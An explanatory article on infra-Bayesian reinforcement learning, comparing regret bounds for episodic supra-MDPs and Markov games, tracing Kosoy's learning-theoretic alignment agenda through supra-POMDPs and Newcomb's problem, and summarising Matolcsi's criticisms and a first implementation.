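regret ≤ 2K · dec(ε) + α + 2Kδ, with ε = √(β/K),

where dec(ε) is the fuzzy coefficient. For episodic supra-MDPs they measure distance step by step along the predicted episode, and show that the regret minus γ times the squared distance can be kept to 2(HSA + 1)/γ for any γ > 0. Adding γε² and choosing the best γ gives

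dec(ε) ≤ 2√(2(HSA + 1)) · ε.

Each halfspace needs about S numbers, and there are about HS of them, so β is of order HS² up to logarithms. With δ = 1/√K, the other two terms are of order H√K and √K. The main term is

K · √(HSA) · √(HS²/K) = H√(S³AK).

The √K depends on the coefficient shrinking in proportion to ε. If it shrank only like √ε, the same calculation would give K^(3/4).

Tian and colleagues' bound is comparable with this one after their rewards are divided by H, which makes an episode's total at most 1. Their bound becomes H(SA)^(1/3)K^(2/3), and the newer one is smaller only if K exceeds S⁷A, which is 40 million episodes with 10 states and 4 actions. Each bound is informative only when it is below K, the largest possible total reward, and the older one is below K only if K exceeds H³SA. If episodes are long, with H at least S², then H³SA is at least S⁷A, so the newer bound is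 smaller whenever the older one is informative.

### Problems with one state

Appel and Kosoy's method also covers bandits with credal sets, which Kosoy had studied in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024). In her setting, a hypothesis is a point in a space of dimension Z, and linear equations that depend on this point determine each action's credal set. The agent can therefore learn about some actions by taking others, and the regret doesn't depend on the number of actions.

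Kosoy's regret bound was proportional to Z²√K. Appel and Kosoy reduce this to Z√K, which matches the dependence on dimension in the classical theory of linear bandits. For Z = 10, this reduces the number of rounds needed to guarantee a given average regret by a factor of about 100. Both bounds also contain potentially large factors that depend on the geometry of the credal sets, including the angle at which these sets meet the boundary of the set of all distributions.

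### The 2026 results

Two papers from 2026 study Tian and colleagues' game again. In February, *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark that adapts to the opponent. It is the maximin value when the opponent may use, at each state, only the rules it actually used in some episode. Against an opponent who never changes, this is the value of the best policy in hindsight. Like Appel and Kosoy's point about the most favorable true model, this ties the benchmark to what Nature did instead of everything it might have done.

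Their algorithm restarts its learning when its rewards fall too far below its estimates. Its regret is of order

min( √K + (CK)^(1/3), √(LK) ),

ignoring factors other than K, where C measures how much the opponent's behavior varies and L is one more than the number of times it changes. This gives √K for a steady opponent but still K^(2/3) in the worst case.

In November, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) achieved √K regret in the worst case too, in *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*. The regret is of order H^(3/2)S√(AK), where S is the total number of states across all steps and the loss at each step is between 0 and 1.

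The paper also explains why the February algorithm could not do this. Suppose the opponent causes no loss at some late state for 990,000 episodes and then a loss of 1 in each of the last 10,000. The average loss at that state never rises above 0.01. The algorithm uses this average at earlier steps, so it counts a total loss of at most 100 there when the true total is 10,000. Forgetting faster reduces this lag but makes the estimates noisier. Liu and colleagues prove that a version of the algorithm with a fixed rate of forgetting has regret at least of order K^(2/3) in the worst case. Their new algorithm instead keeps a large collection of complete tables of future losses, learns which tables to rely on over whole episodes, and mixes the corresponding policies differently at each state.

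### Do these results share a benchmark?

Both 2026 papers state that Appel and Kosoy had already reached √K, but against a weaker benchmark. In Appel and Kosoy's game, Nature moves after seeing the agent's action, while in the other game both players move at once. For example, if the agent wins by naming the same side of a coin as its opponent, it can guarantee a winning probability of 1/2 when they choose simultaneously, but only zero when the opponent sees the agent's choice first.

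For supra-MDPs, however, the difference disappears. Take a polytopic supra-MDP and let Nature's move at state s be a table b that lists one distribution θ_a for each action a, chosen from the corners of T(s, a). There are finitely many such tables. For the tigers there are two, one for each end of the interval. Now let both players move at once. The agent picks action a with probability x(a), and V is the value at the next step. The value of the current state is

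max over x of min over b of Σ_a x(a) · { r(s, a) + E_{θ_a}[V(s′)] }.

Each term of the sum contains a different entry of the table, so Nature can minimize the terms separately. If q(a) is the minimum of the expression in braces, the value is the maximum over x of Σ_a x(a)q(a). This equals the largest q(a), since an average can't exceed its largest member, and it is also the value when Nature sees the action first. By backward induction from the last step, the two values agree everywhere. The argument fails in the coin game because a single choice by the opponent determines the outcome of both actions.

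So the objection is right about Markov games in general but doesn't apply to polytopic supra-MDPs written in this way. The number of tables can be exponential in A, but neither Tian and colleagues' bound nor the 2026 bounds depend on that number.

The remaining difference between the results is how Nature may behave within an episode. Appel and Kosoy let Nature react to everything that has happened in the episode so far. Tian and colleagues and Liu and colleagues assume that Nature fixes a Markov rule before each episode, which depends only on the step and the current state. The November bound therefore doesn't cover poachers who notice that the patrols have stopped, or the coarsened tiger model, in which the risk shifts over the years with hidden connectivity. Adding the history to the state would make the theorem apply, but the number of states would grow exponentially with H.

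The table compares the three worst-case bounds under the same assumptions, a total reward of at most 1 per episode and S states at every step. It omits constants and logarithms.

| Source | Regret | Efficient? | Nature within an episode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tian and colleagues | H(SA)^(1/3)K^(2/3) | Yes | Fixed Markov rule |
| Appel and Kosoy | H√(S³AK) | No | May react to the history |
| Liu and colleagues, November | H^(3/2)S√(AK) | No | Fixed Markov rule |

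The November bound is smaller than Appel and Kosoy's when S > H. Even for ordinary MDPs, no algorithm can do better than order √(HSAK) in the worst case, so Appel and Kosoy's bound is at most a factor of S√H above the optimum.

### Efficiency

Both √K algorithms are far too slow to use. Appel and Kosoy's estimator needs a number of bettors that grows exponentially with the number of states. They also use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that a suitable policy exists, but the theorem doesn't give a fast way to find one. The November algorithm stores every table of future losses on a fine grid. For the two-state tiger problem with 1,000 episodes of 10 years each, it would store more than 10^65 tables.

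Appel and Kosoy ask whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a regret of √K times a polynomial in H, S and A. They point out that one exists if the agent can observe its opponent's moves, but in a supra-MDP that would mean observing Nature's choices, which they call an unnatural assumption. In November 2026, Liu and colleagues still listed an efficient algorithm with √K regret for their own game as an open problem.

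## What part do supra-MDPs play in Kosoy's agenda, and what do critics say?

Supra-MDPs are one family of hypotheses for the kind of learning agent Kosoy wants to understand. Her learning-theoretic agenda aims for a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, which she considers necessary for AI alignment, the problem of building AI that reliably pursues the goals people intend. David Matolcsi has written the most detailed criticism of the agenda's infra-Bayesian part. He considers it an improvement on classical learning theory but finds its guarantees weak.

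### Why Kosoy puts theory first

Kosoy first described the agenda in 2018 and updated it in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). She compares the theory she wants with cryptography. With a good mathematical model of agents, researchers could prove that an AI design is aligned, or at least state a well-supported conjecture that it is. The remaining risk would be that the model's assumptions don't hold, much as a provably secure protocol can fail when a user's password is their birthday. Kosoy prefers this to a chain of heuristic steps, any of which may be wrong or hide an assumption. She considers experiments insufficient on their own because, without a theory, it is hard to know whether their results extend to new domains, scales and algorithms.

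She also argues that every basic question about agents matters for alignment, even if it has no obvious link to safety. She reasons that if nobody understands some aspect of intelligent agency, an AI without it is probably too weak to protect humanity from other AIs, while an AI with it is probably unaligned. The second claim rests on the idea that alignment is a small target, which designers are likely to miss if they don't understand part of what they are building. This claim is more doubtful than the first, since designers can sometimes test or restrict an ability that they have no theory of.

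The agenda starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized agent, which considers all computable environments, gives simpler ones more weight, and maximizes expected reward. AIXI is uncomputable, so an agent that can run needs simpler hypotheses, which will usually not include the true environment. Nor can the agent include every environment. Gelb notes in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) that "no-free-lunch" theorems prevent an agent from treating all environments as equally possible.

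The agenda has three approaches to this problem: infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning, bounding the agent's regret in terms of the distance between the truth and the nearest hypothesis, and using special properties of priors that favor simplicity. On the third, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved in 2011 that a version of AIXI's prior learns to predict any computable, deterministic part of a sequence, even if the rest is uncomputable. This covers Kosoy's example of a world whose even bits are all zero, so that example alone doesn't show that infra-Bayesianism is needed. But the theorem covers only prediction, and by an uncomputable method. The agenda still lists versions for bounded computation and for reinforcement learning as open.

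In 2023, Kosoy wanted to extend her results on bandits to full reinforcement learning, ideally with a theorem that included Tian and colleagues' result as a special case. Appel and Kosoy's √K bound for supra-MDPs achieves much of this, although their algorithm is much slower than Tian and colleagues'. Kosoy's *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list*, which she keeps "more or less up-to-date", still has a heading for robust and infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning.

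The agenda needs more than lists of states and credal sets, however. Planning and learning get harder as the number of states grows, and a sophisticated model of the world has an enormous number. Merging states helps, but Kosoy also wants a compact language for building large models out of parts. One candidate combines processes that don't interact and stacks processes that run on different time scales. It can describe ordinary MDPs whose optimal policies can be computed in time polynomial in the length of the description. Kosoy lists an infra-Bayesian version as future work.

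Supra-MDPs also connect the agenda to game theory. In a two-player zero-sum game, each player can treat the other as Nature. According to Kosoy, two infra-Bayesian agents that play such a game repeatedly and can randomize will converge to a Nash equilibrium if each has the corresponding supra-MDP among its hypotheses.

### From supra-MDPs to causal laws

The general form of a hypothesis in crisp infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning is a crisp causal law. An environment μ gives the probabilities of the next observation after any history of actions and observations. Together with a policy π, it determines a distribution μ^π over infinite histories. A set of environments E generates the law

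Λ(π) = closed convex hull of { μ^π : μ ∈ E }.

A law maps each policy to a credal set over infinite histories, and the agent judges the policy by its worst-case expected loss over that set.

If the agent observes the state, every copolicy of a supra-MDP is an environment, and the copolicies together generate a law. In the tiger model, the policy "always manage" gives a single distribution over histories, because the risk is 0.06 every year. The policy "never manage" gives a credal set that contains a distribution for every way of choosing the yearly risks between 0.08 and 0.2.

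If the agent doesn't observe the full state, the construction needs a state representation, which is a pair of functions f and g. The function f computes the current state from past actions and observations, and g computes the observation from the history of states and actions. If g translates a history of states into observations, f must recover the last state.

A regular decision process (RDP) supplies such functions. It is an MDP with a map B from states to observations, in which at most one next state is compatible with the current state, the action and the next observation. An agent that knows its initial state can therefore always work out its current state. Suppose the tigers' state also records whether the group managed them last year, while the group observes only "extant" or "extinct". This is an RDP, because the group knows whether it managed them. If the state records connectivity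 instead, it is not an RDP, because "extant" is compatible with both 25% and 50%.

A crisp supra-RDP imposes the same condition on every distribution in T(s, a). Because the set is convex, its members must also agree on which state goes with each observation. If one distribution led to state x and another to a different state y, and both states produced the same observation, their average could lead to either state and would break the condition.

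An RDP can be hard to learn even when the agent can compute its state. A combination lock with n binary digits, like the one in Tian and colleagues' proof, needs only about 2n states, which record the position and whether the agent has made a mistake. An agent that doesn't know the code may still need 2^n attempts to open it. Kosoy points out that existing work avoids this problem by assuming that random actions are likely to reach every state, an assumption she considers too restrictive.

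Some laws don't come from any supra-MDP. One is the law of the gambler's coin, whose bias is either 0.25 or 0.75 and never changes. Even a supra-MDP whose state includes the whole history would let Nature choose the bias again after the first flip.

### Hidden states

A crisp supra-POMDP can express the coin. It extends the partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the agent sees only an observation B(s) of the state s. It adds the observation map B to the supra-MDP and replaces the single initial state s₀ with a credal set Θ₀ over initial states. Nature now also picks the distribution of the initial state from Θ₀, and its copolicy may depend on states the agent can't see.

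In the coin example, the hidden state can contain the bias and the latest flip. Nature chooses the bias at the start, and every later transition has precise probabilities. The worst-case probability that two flips differ is then the correct 0.375, instead of the 0.75 that a supra-MDP gave.

Proposition 2 in Gelb's post on crisp supra-decision processes generalizes this construction to every crisp causal law Λ. Call an environment μ compatible with Λ if μ^π belongs to Λ(π) for every policy π. The supra-POMDP for Λ then works as follows:

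- A state is a pair (μ, h) of a compatible environment and a history.
- Θ₀ contains every distribution over compatible environments, each paired with the empty history.
- After action a in state (μ, h), chance draws an observation o from μ(h, a), and the next state is (μ, hao).
- The agent sees only o.

All the Knightian uncertainty is in the choice of μ, and no later transition changes μ. Conversely, every supra-POMDP defines a law, because each copolicy, seen through B, is an environment. Building a supra-POMDP from a law and then taking the law of that model gives back the original law.

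The proposition shows that supra-POMDPs can express every crisp hypothesis, but it doesn't make planning easier. For the two-state tiger model, the construction produces infinitely many states, one for each combination of a compatible environment and a history. The agent also can't use the backward induction that works for supra-MDPs, because it doesn't know which state it is in. Planning over a finite horizon is already PSPACE-hard for ordinary POMDPs, so an efficient general method is very unlikely to exist.

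Some laws require an infinite state space. Kosoy's example is an agent that plays a game against exact copies of itself. The state has to contain Nature's prediction of how the agent would act in every relevant situation, and a finite number of states can't represent that. One of the open problems she lists is to find a class of hypotheses that includes such laws and allows efficient learning.

Kosoy also proposes using supra-POMDPs when an agent cares about something it doesn't observe, such as the number of people with malaria. The agent's reward must then depend on hidden states, and a supra-POMDP can describe these states without the complete description of how the world behaves that an ordinary POMDP would require.

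### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1 million in an opaque box if it expects the agent to take only that box. If it expects the agent to take a transparent box with $1,000 as well, it leaves the opaque box empty. Suppose the predictor is always right. A crisp model that simply lets Nature choose the prediction leads the agent to a bad choice. Nature chooses the prediction that the agent will take both boxes, whatever the agent's policy is. The opaque box is then empty, so taking both is better.

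The formalism lacks a way to express that a wrong prediction can't happen. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* uses contributions for this. A contribution is like a probability distribution, except that its total may be less than 1, and the missing probability represents a logical contradiction. A supracontribution is a closed, convex set of contributions that also contains every contribution smaller than one of its members, down to zero.

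Gelb puts the predicted policy in the hidden state. If the agent acts as predicted, it receives the corresponding payoff. If it doesn't, the transition set contains only the zero contribution, and the process stops without any loss. With a loss of 0 for $1 million and 1 for $1,000, the expected losses are:

| Agent's policy | Nature predicts one box | Nature predicts both boxes | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
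| Take one box | 0 | 0 (contradiction) | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 0 (contradiction) | 1 | 1 |

Nature acts to maximize the agent's loss, and a wrong prediction would not increase that loss, so the best policy is to take one box. This answer is expected, because the modeler has written the predictor's accuracy into the transitions. An ordinary environment in which taking one box pays $1 million would give the same answer. But Gelb's method also handles harder problems of this kind, and it applies to learning. When the problem repeats, an agent with this model among its hypotheses must learn to take one box to have low regret.

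The method relies on pseudocausality, which requires every suboptimal policy to differ from any optimal one in at least one situation that can occur under the suboptimal policy. A version of the problem with transparent boxes breaks this condition. The predictor fills the second box only if it expects the agent to take just that box on seeing it full, so an agent that would take both always finds it empty. In the model, Nature can predict that any agent would take both and leave the box empty, because the agent then never sees a full box and the prediction is never tested. The model therefore gives the same rating to agents that would take both boxes and agents that would take only the full one, although only the latter would really get $1 million.

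On the AXRP podcast in 2021, Kosoy said that infra-Bayesianism "basically solves all the paradoxes" like Newcomb's problem. The transparent version of Newcomb's problem is an exception, but infra-Bayesianism can solve that too if the problem is repeated many times and the predictor sometimes fills the box by mistake. Gelb's theorem states that, when pseudocausality holds, policies optimal for the supra-MDP model become optimal for the original problem as the discount factor approaches 1.

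### Matolcsi's criticism

Matolcsi wrote *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023) while training in alignment research. It gives an example of a trap, an action with irreversible consequences. In one environment, choosing *a* as the first move leads to "Heaven", with the lowest possible loss forever, and choosing *b* leads to "Hell", with the highest. In another environment, the outcomes are swapped. No policy has low regret in both. The example also applies to infra-Bayesian agents, because a single environment is a special case of a law.

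Matolcsi doesn't count this against infra-Bayesianism in particular, since classical theory has the same problem. Kosoy's agenda lists traps as a separate open question, and one of her proposals is to start with actions the agent knows to be safe and use them to discover others. For now, positive results have to exclude traps. Matolcsi reports a theorem by Kosoy that an agent can learn any class of finite-state supra-POMDPs in which it can get from any state to any other, whatever Nature does.

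Episodic supra-MDPs avoid traps by resetting, so an agent that picks Hell loses only one episode. Appel and Kosoy's bound therefore doesn't cover permanent traps such as extinction. It applies to a conservation group that receives a new tiger population in every episode, but not to one that has only a single population.

Matolcsi's main objection is about worlds that turn out better than the agent's hypotheses guarantee. Suppose a bad observation adds 3 to the agent's loss, a wrong action adds 1, and the actions don't affect the observations. The world produces a bad observation in every round whose number is square-free (not divisible by 4, 9, 16 or any other square above 1), which is about 61% of rounds. A flawed policy takes the wrong action for as long as it sees exactly this pattern. The pattern is extremely unlikely in the long run under every finite-state POMDP, so a classical agent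 can have this flaw and still have low regret under all of these hypotheses.

An infra-Bayesian agent may have the flaw too. If its only true hypothesis places no constraint on the observations, Nature can cause a loss of 3 per round by always producing bad ones. The square-free pattern causes a loss of only 2.82, even with the wrong action included, so the flaw doesn't raise the worst-case loss. If the agent also has the hypothesis that rounds divisible by 4 or 9 always bring a good observation, a sensible policy has a worst-case loss of 2, while the flawed policy still loses 2.82 under the square-free pattern. Low regret then rules out the flaw, even though the hypothesis describes only part of the pattern. Matolcsi considers this a real advantage over classical theory, but it depends on the agent having a hypothesis that accounts for most of its good fortune.

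The objection also applies to episodic supra-MDPs, where an agent has no regret as long as it gets the reward its best true model guarantees, even if it could have gotten more.

Matolcsi illustrates this with an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns its hand. When the rain stops and the agent finds a coin, its hypotheses can't explain its good luck, and the guarantee doesn't stop it from touching the stove again. One remedy would be a hypothesis that the stove burns and everything else causes at most some average loss. But if the average is over a fixed period, ever longer runs of good and bad luck will refute the hypothesis. If the average is over the agent's whole discounted life, the hypothesis depends on the discount factor, which the definition of learnability doesn't allow. Episodes provide a natural fixed period, but a long run of bad ones can still refute the hypothesis.

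Kosoy replied in the comments that an agent that touches the stove is exploring, much as early chemists did things that must have looked foolish. Matolcsi answered that his agent has already burned its hand many times, and that it is odd for the guarantee to stop applying because of the weather. Kosoy agreed that a regret bound doesn't rule out such behavior. She expected natural algorithms to behave better, because they follow the best policy for some plausible hypothesis and so would touch the stove only if such a policy included it.

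She then looked for a stronger requirement. A policy is robustly optimal if it is a limit of policies that are optimal when the model contains a little noise. Noise makes every surprise possible, so the policy has to respond sensibly to good luck as well. Kosoy suggested that the agent should converge to such a policy for the true hypothesis, but soon withdrew the idea because a vague hypothesis and a more detailed one can both be true, and there may be no policy that is optimal for both. She tentatively concluded that an agent with rich enough hypotheses may have to touch the stove occasionally, because there will always be some hypothesis under which it could help. The guarantees proven so far do not answer Matolcsi's objection.

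Matolcsi and Kosoy also disagree about whether there exists a class of hypotheses that explains most of the good things that happen and still fits inside the agent. Matolcsi is skeptical. Kosoy considers it a natural assumption, since deep learning shows that simple algorithms can do well across many domains.

In another of Matolcsi's examples, the observations spell out in Morse code a false promise that the agent will get a large reward later if it gives up some reward now. A new promise then follows. With a contrived prior, even an agent that is optimal for that prior acts on these promises for a sizable part of its life. The example does not carry over to the episodic setting, because an episodic supra-MDP has the same credal sets in every episode and so can't express a promise about later episodes.

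Matolcsi makes a separate criticism in *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* (2023). He argues that, under certain extra assumptions, infra-Bayesian agents act as if no event had negative value, not even the creation of people who suffer. This criticism matters for the wider agenda, but the definition of a crisp supra-MDP does not restrict the loss function in this way.

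### The first implementation

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It stores a finite list of evaluators, each consisting of a weighted probability distribution and a constant. After an observation, the agent adds the value of the histories that the observation ruled out to each constant, so it doesn't abandon its earlier plan. It picks the policy with the highest worst-case value. With only one evaluator, it should behave like a Bayesian agent, and the two agents' results were identical in four two-armed bandit problems.

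In another bandit problem, the reward probability lies between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2, and it may change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which limits its regret to 0.3 per step. A Bayesian agent that is certain arm 1 is better can have a regret of up to 0.5 per step. But the paper acknowledges that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose arm 2.

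The "trap bandit" experiment tests learning. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, and the other with probability 0.3. In a risky world, the first arm also has a small chance of giving a reward of −1000. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to the world being risky. The Bayesian agents start with a 99% or 1% probability that it is, and either choose greedily or use Thompson sampling, which picks actions according to a randomly drawn hypothesis. The table shows each agent's regret at the end of a run.

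| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior 99% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior 1% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, prior 1% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian, prior 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent has a large advantage only over Bayesian agents with a badly wrong prior. The regret figures imply that each pull of the dangerous arm adds 9.6 to regret in a risky world, while each pull of the other arm adds 0.4 in a safe one. A greedy Bayesian agent that knew which arm had the higher expected reward would therefore avoid the dangerous arm if it put the chance of a risky world above 4%. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret of 39.6 amounts to 99 pulls of the worse arm, so it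 hardly ever used the better one.

For Newcomb's problem, Aryal and colleagues put $1 in the transparent box and $10 in the opaque one, and varied the predictor's accuracy α. Taking one box earns 10α on average and taking both earns 11 − 10α, so one box is better when α is above 0.55. The agent chose the better option on both sides of this threshold. It knew the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so the experiment tested its decision rule and not learning.

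All these problems are stateless, so an action never affects which situation the agent faces next. The experiments therefore don't test supra-MDPs, where the agent must plan through uncertain transitions. The "trap" is a rare large loss, after which the agent can carry on as before, so it isn't a trap in Matolcsi's sense. Aryal and colleagues report that their regret bounds are still linear, whereas the bounds for episodic supra-MDPs grow only with √K. They name multi-step decision problems as future work, some of which is already underway.
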